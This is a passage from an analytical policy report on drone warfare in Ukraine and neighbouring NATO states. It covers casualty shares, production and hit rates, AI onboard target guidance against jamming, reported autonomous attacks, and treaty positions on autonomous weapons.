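As in Nagorno-Karabakh, tallies based on video overstate drones' share of the damage, because mine blasts and most shell strikes aren't filmed. Video also makes drones look more accurate than they are, because nobody posts the footage when jamming brings down an FPV drone.

Several weapons often hit the same target, and whoever films the last strike tends to get the credit. A tank may lose a track to a mine and take damage from artillery before an FPV drone destroys it and records the result. *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the War in Ukraine*, a white paper based partly on a visit in October 2025, reports that armoured vehicles and guns near the front can each face dozens of attacks a day. But counting only the final strike can also understate what drones do. Joshi pointed out that artillery crews rely on drones to find targets and observe where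 shells land, so he regards the two weapons as almost symbiotic.

Those reporting Russian losses to drones also have incentives to report high figures. Ukraine wants its allies to pay for drones, and Zelensky's figure reached English-speaking readers through a government outlet. Units and manufacturers with high scores can make a better case for funding. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that since the start of winter drones had killed or disabled at least 8,776 more Russians than Moscow could replace. His brigade claims about a sixth of Russian losses, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*. Small Wars Journal's *Drones Are Game-Changing, But They Are Not the Answer* (2025) warns that excitement and institutional bias pervade public reporting on drones.

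The armies' behavior is better evidence of the effect of drones than any of the percentages. According to the white paper, vehicles can barely move within about 15 km of the front, and infantry walk 10 to 15 km to their positions. In August 2026 the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* put the depth of the kill zone at 15 to 25 km on each side of the line. Armies don't restrict their own movement this much just to support propaganda. Drones very probably cause most casualties on both sides, but the public evidence can't settle whether the share is closer to 65 or 85 percent.

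### Millions of drones a year

According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPVs a year. The Centre calls this a 900 percent increase, but by its own numbers output grew 900-fold. Horowitz and colleagues estimate output of 4 million uncrewed systems of all kinds for 2025 and expect 5 to 6 million in 2026. The two estimates for 2025 cannot both be right, because the total for all uncrewed systems is lower than the figure for FPVs alone.

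Some of the confusion comes from mixing up output and capacity. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* projects a capacity of 7 million drones for 2026. In June a Ukrainian deputy defence minister spoke of 20 million a year if allies provided the money. Neither figure measures how many drones reached the troops.

Most figures for Russia are outside estimates. Andrius Kubilius, the European commissioner for defence, said in March 2026 that Russia could deploy 7 to 9 million drones that year (Kohanets, *Russia Could Field Up to 9 Million Drones in 2026*). Russia builds the Geran-2, its version of Iran's long-range Shahed-136, which flies up to 2,000 km and explodes on its target. According to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine*, Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025, five times as many as in 2024.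 That is about 150 a day. Russia advertised a goal of building up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day in 2026.

Ukraine's army uses most of the drones that the country's factories make. Ukraine uses up about 9,000 a day, according to the Hoover Institution. That is about 3.3 million a year, which is at least compatible with the production estimates.

### How often a drone hits

Watling and his RUSI colleague Nick Reynolds, who did fieldwork with Ukrainian forces, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their target, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Most of those that struck an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. FPVs were much better at wounding infantry.

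Jakub Jajcay, a foreign volunteer who served on an FPV drone team in the Donbas for six months, published his own statistics in an article. *How Ukraine is Adapting, Enduring, and Striking Back* (Kofman and Evans, 2025) discusses the article and includes excerpts from an interview. In 43 percent of his team's sorties, the drone hit the intended target and exploded. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions that the team had to refuse, for example because of bad weather or faulty equipment. Most sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit. One team is a tiny sample, but Jajcay counted failures as well as hits, and his lower range fits RUSI's.

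Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent for the Lancet, a larger loitering munition, by mid-2024. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, repeats the figure, which covers attacks on guns, radars and air-defence launchers. The Lancet is a better weapon than an FPV and may well hit more often, but a rate based on a military's own record of attacks probably leaves out many drones that never found a target.

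Ukrainian officers told RUSI researchers that only about 10 long-range drones in a salvo of 100 to 150 usually reach a well-defended site, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Marcel Plichta studied Ukraine's strikes on Russian military and industrial sites from June 2022 to January 2025 and still found that they imposed severe costs. Each drone costs $20,000 to $80,000, so hitting an oil refinery justifies losing many of them.

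For the front as a whole, only a crude calculation is possible. Ukraine's General Staff counted nearly 164,000 Russian casualties from February to June 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*. That is about 1,100 a day. If drones caused 80 percent of them and Ukraine used 9,000 drones a day, drones caused about ten casualties for every hundred used. This assumes Ukraine's counts are accurate and includes drones that only scouted, carried supplies or attacked vehicles. The result is still useful for comparison with a similar calculation for artillery by the best-known sceptic of the drone revolution.

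### Horowitz and Biddle

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that war has entered an age of "precise mass". *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, by Horowitz and Kahn, defines this as the use of large numbers of cheap, increasingly autonomous and accurate weapons. Precision used to be expensive, so even rich armies had few precise weapons and hesitated to lose them. Commercial factories, better software and satellite guidance have made it cheap. A weaker state can now build thousands of accurate weapons and afford to have most of them shot down. The defender may spend five to a hundred times as much on each shot as the attacker spent on the drone. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, goes further and argues in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that the changes in Ukraine amount to a revolution in military affairs.

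In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), Stephen Biddle of Columbia University noted that Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half. In 1943 alone, Germany lost 113 percent of the tanks it had at the start of the year, yet few people concluded that tanks were obsolete. Biddle estimated that Ukrainian artillery, with drones spotting for it, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He called this an incremental change, because soldiers had learned to disperse, take cover and hide.

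In September 2022 Ukraine retook more than 6,000 square kilometres around Kharkiv in under two weeks, while its offensive at Kherson advanced slowly. Biddle (2022), in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, attributes the difference to Russia's defences, since the technology was the same in both places. Russia had put its better units into deep, prepared positions at Kherson and left Kharkiv thinly held, with little behind the front line. Biddle traces this pattern back to 1917, with attackers breaking through quickly only when the defence is shallow, lacks reserves or is unwilling to fight.

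Biddle's artillery calculation was always more open to challenge than he acknowledged. His figure of eight casualties per hundred rounds is nearly three times the figure for the Second World War, and it assumes that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties, which is no longer true. But the rough equivalent for drones is ten casualties per hundred, so one drone does not seem much deadlier than one shell. This supports Biddle on lethality, though Horowitz could reply that Ukraine builds the drones in workshops, whereas it depended on its allies for much of its artillery ammunition.

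The territorial record since then mostly favours Biddle. According to Bolton and Nagl's *Innovation and Adaptation* (2026), Russia took only about 4,100 square kilometres in 2024, despite enormous losses, and about a third more than that in 2025. Horowitz and colleagues attribute Ukraine's recovery of about 200 square kilometres (78 square miles) over five days in February 2026 largely to drones, but that is a thirtieth of what Ukraine retook around Kharkiv before FPV drones became important. The Latvian intelligence service concluded that drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side. Ukraine's surprise attack into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 did advance quickly at first, against a thinly held border, as Biddle would have predicted.

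Horowitz's best evidence is that by September 2026 Russia's advance had slowed and it was losing 3.5 times as many soldiers per square kilometre as before. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* explains why a successful assault now tends to stall. Strikes on the roads behind the attackers slow their supplies, they lose momentum, and the defenders have time to form a new line. Biddle would expect a defender to need reserves and prepared positions for this. Ukraine is short of infantry but seems to get part of the same effect from drones, which is an important change for any outnumbered army.

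It is hard to tell how much of Ukraine's resilience in 2026 came from better drones, because observers disagreed about which side had them. In April, the Institute for the Study of War judged that Ukrainian innovations had shifted the advantage to Ukraine (Fortune, 2026). Hvylya's *15 Soldiers Per Kilometer* reports that Michael Kofman, returning from the front that spring, thought Ukraine was doing better than expected despite losing its edge in drones. If Kofman was right, something other than a drone advantage was helping Ukraine hold the line.

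Horowitz is right that weak states can now afford large numbers of accurate weapons, and Biddle is right that these weapons have not brought back quick victories. A fast, deep advance through a well-prepared defence would be evidence against Biddle's claim. That claim may soon be tested, because Ukraine has begun hitting Russian supply lines 30 to 100 km behind the front, and both these strikes and new mechanised attacks were under way in August 2026.

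### What a smaller army can infer

FPV drones have had nearly ideal conditions in Ukraine. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, writes in Foreign Affairs that neither side controls the air and neither has managed large-scale manoeuvre since mid-2023. Small infantry groups probe fixed lines, and drone pilots work from prepared positions a few kilometres away. In War on the Rocks, Salinas and LeVay revise their earlier view and compare drones to medieval cavalry, which on one account dominated because the infantry of the time was bad. Drones may likewise seem dominant because neither army can do much else. Armenia has to plan for an enemy that controls the air and could attack drone pilots, their depots and the roads before a front has settled.

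Some of Ukraine's achievements depend less on a static front. Its naval drones drove Russia's fleet out of Sevastopol and then reached it at Novorossiysk, hundreds of nautical miles away. Its workshops are so scattered that Russian strikes have not seriously reduced drone production. A small country could try to copy the naval attacks if it has a coast, or the scattered production if it has a few thousand competent engineers.

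Ukraine used drones partly to make up for its shortage of artillery shells, so some of their success reflects that shortage. The shortage can also raise the 70 to 80 percent figure because it is a share. If artillery fires less for lack of ammunition, the drones' share rises even if they kill no more people. An army with plenty of shells should expect a lower figure and has good reason to keep its guns. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst, explained in The Cipher Brief's *What the US Can Learn from Ukraine's Drone Revolution* that drones cannot match the volume of fire of other weapons because their cheap radios interfere with one another and each pilot needs a lot of training.

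European allies pay for many of Ukraine's drones, and the European Union earmarked €6 billion for drones in a €90 billion loan. Even so, Ukraine has $25 to 40 billion of defence production capacity that it can't afford to use. At $500 each, 9,000 drones a day would cost about $1.6 billion a year, roughly Armenia's defence budget. Armenia has a much shorter front to defend and would need fewer drones, but it has no comparable group of donors. A small state would also need parts. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the Chinese share of components in Ukrainian drones had fallen to about 38 percent by 2025, but Kasapoglu's *Ukraine's Drone War* still describes the industry as deeply reliant on China. A small state with the same reliance could see its production stall if China sided with its enemy.

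Drone stockpiles also go out of date quickly. Ukrainian FPVs grew from seven-inch to thirteen-inch models within about two years to carry more equipment, while Russian troops added nets, bar armour and short-range jammers to their vehicles. One pilot told Lawfare that someone who left the front seven days ago is about seven days behind. If a government stockpiles this year's model, next year's jammers may stop most of those drones. It would do better to buy a modest number for training and spend the rest of the money on engineers, spare parts and factories that can change a design within weeks.

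Redesign on that schedule requires reports from soldiers in combat, which a country at peace doesn't have. It can gain some of that experience by inviting Ukrainians to play the enemy in exercises. Western forces have held such exercises for two years and, according to Kofman in One Decision's *Russia-Ukraine War Ground Truth*, have not done well in them.

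## Ukraine: how jamming creates demand for onboard target guidance

Many of Ukraine's FPV drones miss their targets, and jamming has been a leading cause. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units' hit rates had fallen to 30 to 50 percent, and that new pilots might manage only 10 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. An army in this position can hunt the jammers, train better pilots, or build drones that rely less on radio. The last option has taken Ukraine closest to autonomous weapons, although most of the evidence concerns drones that strike a target a person has chosen.

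### Why the link fails near the target

An FPV pilot needs the camera picture and the radio controls until impact, because the target may move and a small error in the last seconds is enough to make the drone miss. The link is usually weakest then, because the drone is far from its pilot, close to the enemy's jammers, and low enough for hills and trees to block the signal. Armies once reserved jammers for their most valuable equipment, but by late 2024 The Christian Science Monitor was describing them as common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles.

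Onboard target guidance removes the need for a link to the pilot in the final stretch, because software takes over once the pilot has marked a target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test its reporter watched outside Kyiv of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When the monitor showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer can guide the drone for the last 500 metres.

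Onboard target guidance only works if the pilot can see and mark the target before jamming cuts the video. If jamming starts before the drone is close enough for its camera to recognise a vehicle, the pilot cannot mark a target, and the drone would have to find one on its own. Jamming therefore creates demand for onboard guidance first, and for autonomous weapons only where the link fails that early or where the drone flies so far that its pilot has no reliable link.

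### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a drone reaches the target area with probability 0.7. It then keeps its link to the pilot during the final approach with probability 0.4, and if it does, the pilot hits with probability 0.6. Onboard guidance doesn't need the link, but it is slightly less accurate than the pilot and hits with probability 0.5. The ordinary drone costs $500 and the guided one $650.

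| Drone | Hits per launch | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted, with jamming | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.168 | about $2,980 |
| Guided, with jamming | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | about $1,860 |
| Piloted, without jamming | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | about $1,190 |

Under jamming, guidance doubles the number of hits and cuts the cost of each by more than a third. Without jamming, it wastes money because the pilot does better with the cheaper drone. At these prices, the guided drone costs less per hit whenever the link lasts through fewer than about 64 percent of final approaches.

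The result also depends on how good the software is. If its hit probability were below about 0.31, the army would do better to keep buying piloted drones and accept the losses. But a real guided drone can keep its pilot. If the pilot steers until the link breaks and the software then takes over, the example gives 0.378 hits per launch, at about $1,720 per hit.

### What users and makers report

The official who spoke to Reuters in 2024 predicted that AI-operated FPV drones could reach hit rates of around 80 percent. In the example, the hit rate cannot exceed 70 percent with any software, because 30 percent of drones never reach the target area. The official may have been counting only the drones that arrive, or expecting fewer losses on the way. The prediction also came from a government that needed money for the technology.

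In March, Breaking Defense (2025) reported on the findings of Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, and described guided drones as three or four times as likely to hit as piloted ones, compared with about twice as likely in the example. A factor of three would require the link to survive only 28 percent of final approaches or the software to hit 72 percent of the time. A factor of four would require 21 percent or 96 percent. Very heavy jamming could explain such results, but a 96 percent hit rate is hard to believe. Bondar does not sell drones, but an outside analyst has to get much of her information from officers and companies that want the investment.

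Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, does sell them. He told NPR that artificial intelligence "can make you 10,000 times more effective". He was speaking broadly, but a drone that never failed would be only about six times as effective as the jammed, piloted drone in the example.

Pilots have less to gain commercially. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. His account is good evidence that the software can work in combat, but one success isn't enough to estimate a hit rate.

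Another pilot, Bohdan of the 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tested AI targeting and found it "still raw, unfinished tech". It struggled with moving targets, such as a vehicle crossing rough ground. The Fourth Law's drone did follow a moving car in October 2026, but on a road and at a site the company had picked.

The piloted drone in the example also performs worse than many real ones. It hits on 17 percent of launches, while RUSI's fieldwork implied 20 to 40 percent and the official gave 30 to 50 percent for most units. A guided drone that hits 35 percent of the time would be little or no improvement for a good pilot in a lightly jammed sector. Guidance helps most where jamming is heavy or the pilots are new. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, considers the jamming problem that frustrated the FPV volunteer Jakub Jajcay largely solved. That may be right,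 but showing it would require repeating his count for guided drones, including the launches that failed.

### From a few thousand to tens of thousands

Breaking Defense put the number of AI-guided drones at about 10,000, or 0.5 percent of purchases, though Bondar cautioned that the total might be much higher. Ukraine reportedly uses 9,000 drones a day, so 10,000 would last little more than a day. Bondar estimated that the military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million.

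Breaking Defense expected this to bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which is too high. If half a fleet hits three or four times as often and the other half is unchanged, the fleet scores 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. Any further increase would have to come from buying more drones.

It is unclear whether Ukraine reached the target of half. The reports from 2026 describe wide use without giving a share:

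- In May, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* cited the British military broadcaster Forces News, which described software that locks onto vehicles or people and steers the last several hundred metres. UNITED24 has the Ukrainian government's backing.
- Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in a Norwegian engineering weekly, reported in June that people still flew the drones by hand and that neural networks recognised objects and steered the final part.
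- In August an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment described drones that complete their mission after jamming cuts the link, in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).
- By October dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis, according to NPR.

Trench Art dates the large-scale use of guidance on short-range FPVs to 2025, and on "middle strike" drones, which attack targets well behind the front, to 2026. The best-documented of these larger drones is the Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 km, made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. An unnamed defence source told the military publisher Janes in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in about three months, and that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan,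 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is roughly 110 Hornets a day, or about one percent of Ukraine's drones, but each can reach much more valuable targets than an FPV.

Ukraine has been slower to use the software against other drones. Human pilots have flown interceptors since August 2025. Varenikova (2026) reported for the New York Times in June that interceptor drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since the previous November. Russia launched about 150 one-way attack drones a day in 2025, so dozens of strikes over seven months are little more than a trial.

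### Too few trained pilots

Ukraine's shortage of trained pilots is another reason to buy guidance. The official's figures suggest that new pilots hit their targets as little as a third to a fifth as often as most units did. Forces News reported that AI-assisted targeting helps inexperienced operators in particular.

A beginner in the worked example might hit with probability 0.3 when the link holds, half the experienced pilot's rate. Under jamming, that beginner would average 0.084 hits per launch. Onboard guidance would raise this to 0.35, more than four times as many, if the beginner can still fly to the area and mark a target. Reports of a three- or fourfold improvement would make sense if they came from units with many new pilots.

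Guidance helps a beginner even without jamming, because he would score only 0.21 with an ordinary drone. An army that completely overcame jamming might therefore keep buying the software.

The shortage of pilots may be a stronger reason than jamming to go beyond onboard guidance. Software that flies the last 500 metres reduces the skill a pilot needs but saves very little time, because someone still has to fly each drone to the area and look for a target. An army would need software that also searches for targets to let one person launch ten drones at once.

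### Drones that choose their own targets

Until at least 2025, Ukrainian software mostly did one job at a time. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes systems that recognise objects, track them or navigate, but typically do not find, select and engage a target by themselves. Valle's article adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

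The technical gap between flying a drone automatically to a target a human has chosen and letting the drone choose the target is fairly small. Azhnyuk told NPR that the same kind of image recognition lets a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one without a human. The Fourth Law's software was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. For now, humans select the target, according to his staff.

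The most direct claim that Ukraine has used an autonomous weapon comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He told New Scientist that in 2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator mode". The drones had no link to an operator and attacked whatever they recognised. People later flew other drones into the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*.

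This is better evidence than anyone has produced for the Kargu-2 in Libya, because a named person in the industry describes a particular attack and its result. But UNITED24 calls his statements the only evidence, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the report as unconfirmed in August 2026. Kokhanovskyy supplies drone technology and made the statements at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, as Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) notes. If the test took place as he says, it would be the clearest known use of an autonomous weapon against people in this war, but it would not show that Ukraine adopted such weapons afterwards.

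The Hornet is harder to classify, and its classification matters more than that of ten quadcopters because Ukraine uses it in large numbers. Janes describes its optical system as capable of "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", which would make it an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, at least in that mode. But "AI guidance and targeting" could mean that the Hornet picks out a truck from everything on a road, or that it follows a truck that an operator has confirmed. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) says that the drone can reportedly identify targets automatically, but that the AI's precise role is very difficult to know.

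A Russian security source quoted by the state news agency Tass said that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly pre-programmed routes, while operators still control some sent against the most valuable targets. Following a set route is only autonomous navigation, so the Russian account doesn't show what the Hornet does when it encounters a moving convoy.

By late 2026, Ukraine's use of onboard guidance is well documented, but the only evidence that it has used weapons that search for targets is one man's account of a test and descriptions of what the Hornet can do. Governments and companies could clarify much of this but seldom do. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, observes that they seem unwilling to say whether the best-known cases involved fully autonomous weapons.

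### Russia's drones

Russia is developing the same technology. On 6 July 2026 one of its drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, and killed three civilians. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, two academics who favour binding rules, describe the attack in Asia Times, relying on a New York Times report. Someone had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and its software selected the exact point to strike as it approached. That point was probably the propane tanks, which the software could recognise.

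This attack falls between onboard guidance and a free search. A person chose the place and the software chose the object, so under a strict reading the drone selected its own target. A rule against autonomous target selection might have covered the software's choice, but not the earlier human decision to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

Russia has also defended military AI in principle. In November 2025 its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that AI can make weapons much more effective and reduce errors, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Ukraine therefore has to plan for an opponent that is building AI weapons and publicly defends them, so it would have a motive to develop its own even if jamming became less of a problem.

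### Cables, decoys and bad weather

An army can also avoid jamming without autonomy by using fibre-optic drones. A thin cable that unwinds as the drone flies carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. There is no radio signal to jam, and the pilot can steer, change targets or turn away until impact. Bohdan, the pilot who found AI targeting unfinished, expected such drones to become more common.

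The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* lists fibre-optic drones, glide bombs and Geran-2s among the weapons Russia used in a months-long campaign against Ukrainian logistics. The institute judges that the campaign probably enabled Russian advances towards Pokrovsk and later near Huliaipole. It is impossible to say how much the fibre-optic drones contributed, but they were evidently good enough for a major operation.

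In the worked example, a fibre-optic drone that reached the area as often as the others would score 0.42 hits per launch, more than the guided drone. It would also be cheaper per hit if it cost less than about $780. In practice it may reach the area less often, because the cable limits its range, adds weight, and can snag or break. Cables suit attacks across a static front, but would be little use to a Hornet flying 200 km. They also don't ease the shortage of pilots, since each drone still needs one from launch to impact.

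Over short distances, a state facing jamming can guide its drones by cable instead of software, and a person stays in control throughout. The argument that jamming makes autonomy unavoidable is much stronger for long flights, where a cable is not an option.

Guidance software has weaknesses unrelated to jamming. Fog, smoke or thick foliage may block the camera's view and break its lock on the target. Thermal cameras help in the dark but not in every kind of weather. Decoys are another possible defence, especially against software that identifies targets by shape. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (October 2026), a Ukrainian article on drone autonomy, discusses both the possibility that jamming will lose its effect and the use of dummy targets against AI guidance. If dummies work, plywood decoys may be the cheapest defence against guided drones, and the side with better software will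 gain less than the example suggests.

Misidentification does the most damage when nobody checks the target. Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and trucks, and civilians drive behind the front. A person looking at a poor picture may also be unsure, as when Mex hit what appeared to be a tank. But with onboard guidance, he knows where he sent the drone and can decide not to mark a target. A drone that searches alone will attack whatever matches its training, including a friendly tank or a farmer's truck.

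### What Ukraine says about human control

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires humans to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to an August 2026 UNITED24 article. The article also says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. The prohibition therefore appears to be an internal rule, which the ministry could presumably relax without a public decision.

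It is hard to see how such a rule would apply to a jammed FPV. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link is down, nobody can verify the target in that time, or call off the attack when a soldier raises his hands or a civilian car pulls up. The check has to happen when the pilot marks the target. A person has still chosen the target, as with an artillery shell already in the air, but has less control than the words "final stages" suggest.

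Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine. His objection doesn't fit the Lupynis very well, since its pilot flies it to the area and picks the target. It would apply to a Hornet if its software proposed a target and left the operator a few seconds to agree. Several governments argued similarly, in views the UN published in 2024, that nominal human input does not count as human control.

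### Ukraine's position on a treaty

The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report to the General Assembly on autonomous weapons includes views from Russia, the United States and Moldova, but not from Ukraine. It covers only views received by 25 May, so Ukraine may have submitted its own later.

A year later Ukraine did set out its views on military AI in general, in a submission to the UN. It warned of an arms race and "particularly the emergence of fully autonomous weapon systems operating without human intervention". It also listed the risks of excessive reliance on AI, loss of human control and civilian deaths from faulty target identification. It said that it uses military AI only in self-defence. Ukraine listed the political declarations and summit statements it has supported and noted that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons with AI, but it did not ask for a binding instrument.

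President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that "we need global rules – now – for how AI can be used in weapons," and called this as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But the President of Ukraine's *Speech by the President During the General Debate* (2025) also makes a case for relying on weapons. He told delegates that "weapons decide who survives", that international law does not work without powerful friends, and that Ukraine was opening up its arms exports.

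These positions are compatible, but "global rules" might mean a treaty, a political declaration or limits on who may obtain the technology. Zelensky compared the problem to nuclear proliferation and worried about terrorists and cartels, and Ukraine's submission also mentions proliferation. Rules against proliferation could restrict newcomers without affecting Ukraine's own drones, so his speech is weaker evidence of support for a binding instrument than it sounds.

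In September 2026, Zelensky warned that the war had to end before AI began making its own decisions on the battlefield, which could happen as early as the following year, according to РБК-Україна's *Зеленський* (2026). His warning had become more urgent, and it fits what Ukrainian and Russian companies could build by then. There is no clear sign that Ukraine's policy changed with it. When the Geneva talks ran past their deadline that November, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) listed the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and counted some 100 states in favour, but did not place Ukraine in either group.

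Ukraine would give up little under the current two-tier approach. FPVs that strike a target a pilot has marked would probably stay legal, but a "Terminator mode" that attacks soldiers would not, and the Hornet might face limits on where and for how long it could search. Russia is the larger difficulty for Ukraine, because it opposes binding rules and voted against the UN resolution on military AI that Ukraine co-sponsored. If Ukraine joined a treaty and Russia refused, the treaty would restrict only Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers.

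## States bordering Russia: arming after a neighbour's war

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland and Romania have learned about drones from Ukraine's losses and from incursions into their own airspace, without fighting Russia in this war. The three Baltic states, with about six million people between them, are clearly small states. Finland and Romania fit the definition less well, and Poland fits it least. All six are covered by NATO's defence guarantee. Romania does not border Russia, but Russian drones regularly attack Ukrainian ports just across the Danube.

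These countries are a test of whether fear of a stronger neighbour makes governments reject limits on weapons, and the evidence from 2025 is mixed. Five of the six were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but four of them stopped abstaining on the UN resolution on autonomous weapons and apparently voted for it.

### Drones over NATO territory

On the night of 9 September 2025, during a large attack on Ukraine, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down up to four of them, the first time in this war that NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over NATO territory. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap decoys made of foam and plywood. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Russia denied targeting Poland.

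Four days later a Russian attack drone spent about 50 minutes over Romania. F-16 pilots followed it but held their fire because of the risk to people on the ground. In July two Gerbera drones had flown into Lithuania from Belarus, and one, carrying explosives, crashed on a military training ground. Lists of these incidents often include three piloted aircraft, the Russian MiG-31s that entered Estonian airspace for 12 minutes on 19 September.

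These incidents were minor by Ukraine's standards. On its worst night of 2025, Poland faced about an eighth as many drones as Russia launched at Ukraine on an average day. But that night showed how expensive it is to shoot down drones from fighters. A fighter's air-to-air missile costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, while a Gerbera drone costs perhaps ten thousand. An air force can afford to fire such missiles at drones for one night, but not every night for a year.

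Latvia also cited the incursions in defending its decision to leave the mine treaty. Its delegate referred to "recent airspace violations of several neighboring states", according to an automatic transcript of a meeting of the General Assembly's disarmament committee (United Nations, *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting*, 2025). Mines can't stop drones, so Latvia was using the incursions as evidence of Russia's intentions. The incursions can't have caused the decision, because Latvia had given notice in June, before any of the incidents described above.

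### What they ordered and what they have

Poland ordered 24 Bayraktar TB2 armed drones in May 2021, six months after Armenia's defeat and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Romania ordered 18 in 2023 for about $321 million. In May 2025 Poland signed a framework agreement for roughly 10,000 Warmates, small loitering munitions from the Polish company WB Group. The agreement sets terms for later orders, so it doesn't mean that the army already has that many. A person chooses the targets for both the TB2 and the Warmate.

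After September 2025 the emphasis moved to defence. That November Poland and Romania began to deploy Merops, an American system that launches small interceptor drones from a pickup truck. Much of the rest was still a plan at that point:

- Polish officials said in December 2025 that a chain of anti-drone defences along the eastern border would cost more than €2 billion and take two years to complete. Poland signed the main contract, for a system called SAN, in January 2026.
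- The European Commission's roadmap of October 2025 proposed a European drone defence network with a first capability by the end of 2026 and full operation a year later.
- The Baltic states had spoken of a "drone wall" since 2024. The phrase suggests a barrier, but it refers to sensors, jammers and interceptors that each country would buy gradually.

These governments can afford more than Armenia. Lithuania budgeted about €4.8 billion for defence in 2026, or 5.4 percent of its economic output, and Latvia about €2.2 billion, or 4.9 percent. Lithuania has about as many people as Armenia but spends roughly three times as much, and it expects allies to fight beside it. Other NATO members patrol its skies, so it doesn't have to rely on drones as a substitute for an air force.

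Autonomy is clearest in the interceptors. Merops uses onboard target guidance against other drones. The Latvian company Origin Robotics makes a similar interceptor, the Blaze. Radar directs it towards an intruder and its camera locks on, but the company says an operator authorises the attack. The two-tier approach would probably permit both, since they attack only uncrewed aircraft.

Estonia's best-known military robot is Milrem Robotics' THeMIS, a tracked vehicle about the size of a small car. Ukrainian troops have used it to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. The THeMIS shows that an Estonian company can build ground robots, but not that Estonia's army depends on them or lets them choose targets. Governments and manufacturers don't present any of the purchases described here as a weapon that searches for people on its own.

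### Leaving the bans on mines and cluster munitions

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, often called the Oslo Convention, bans weapons that scatter many bomblets, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Of the six states, only Lithuania had joined both.

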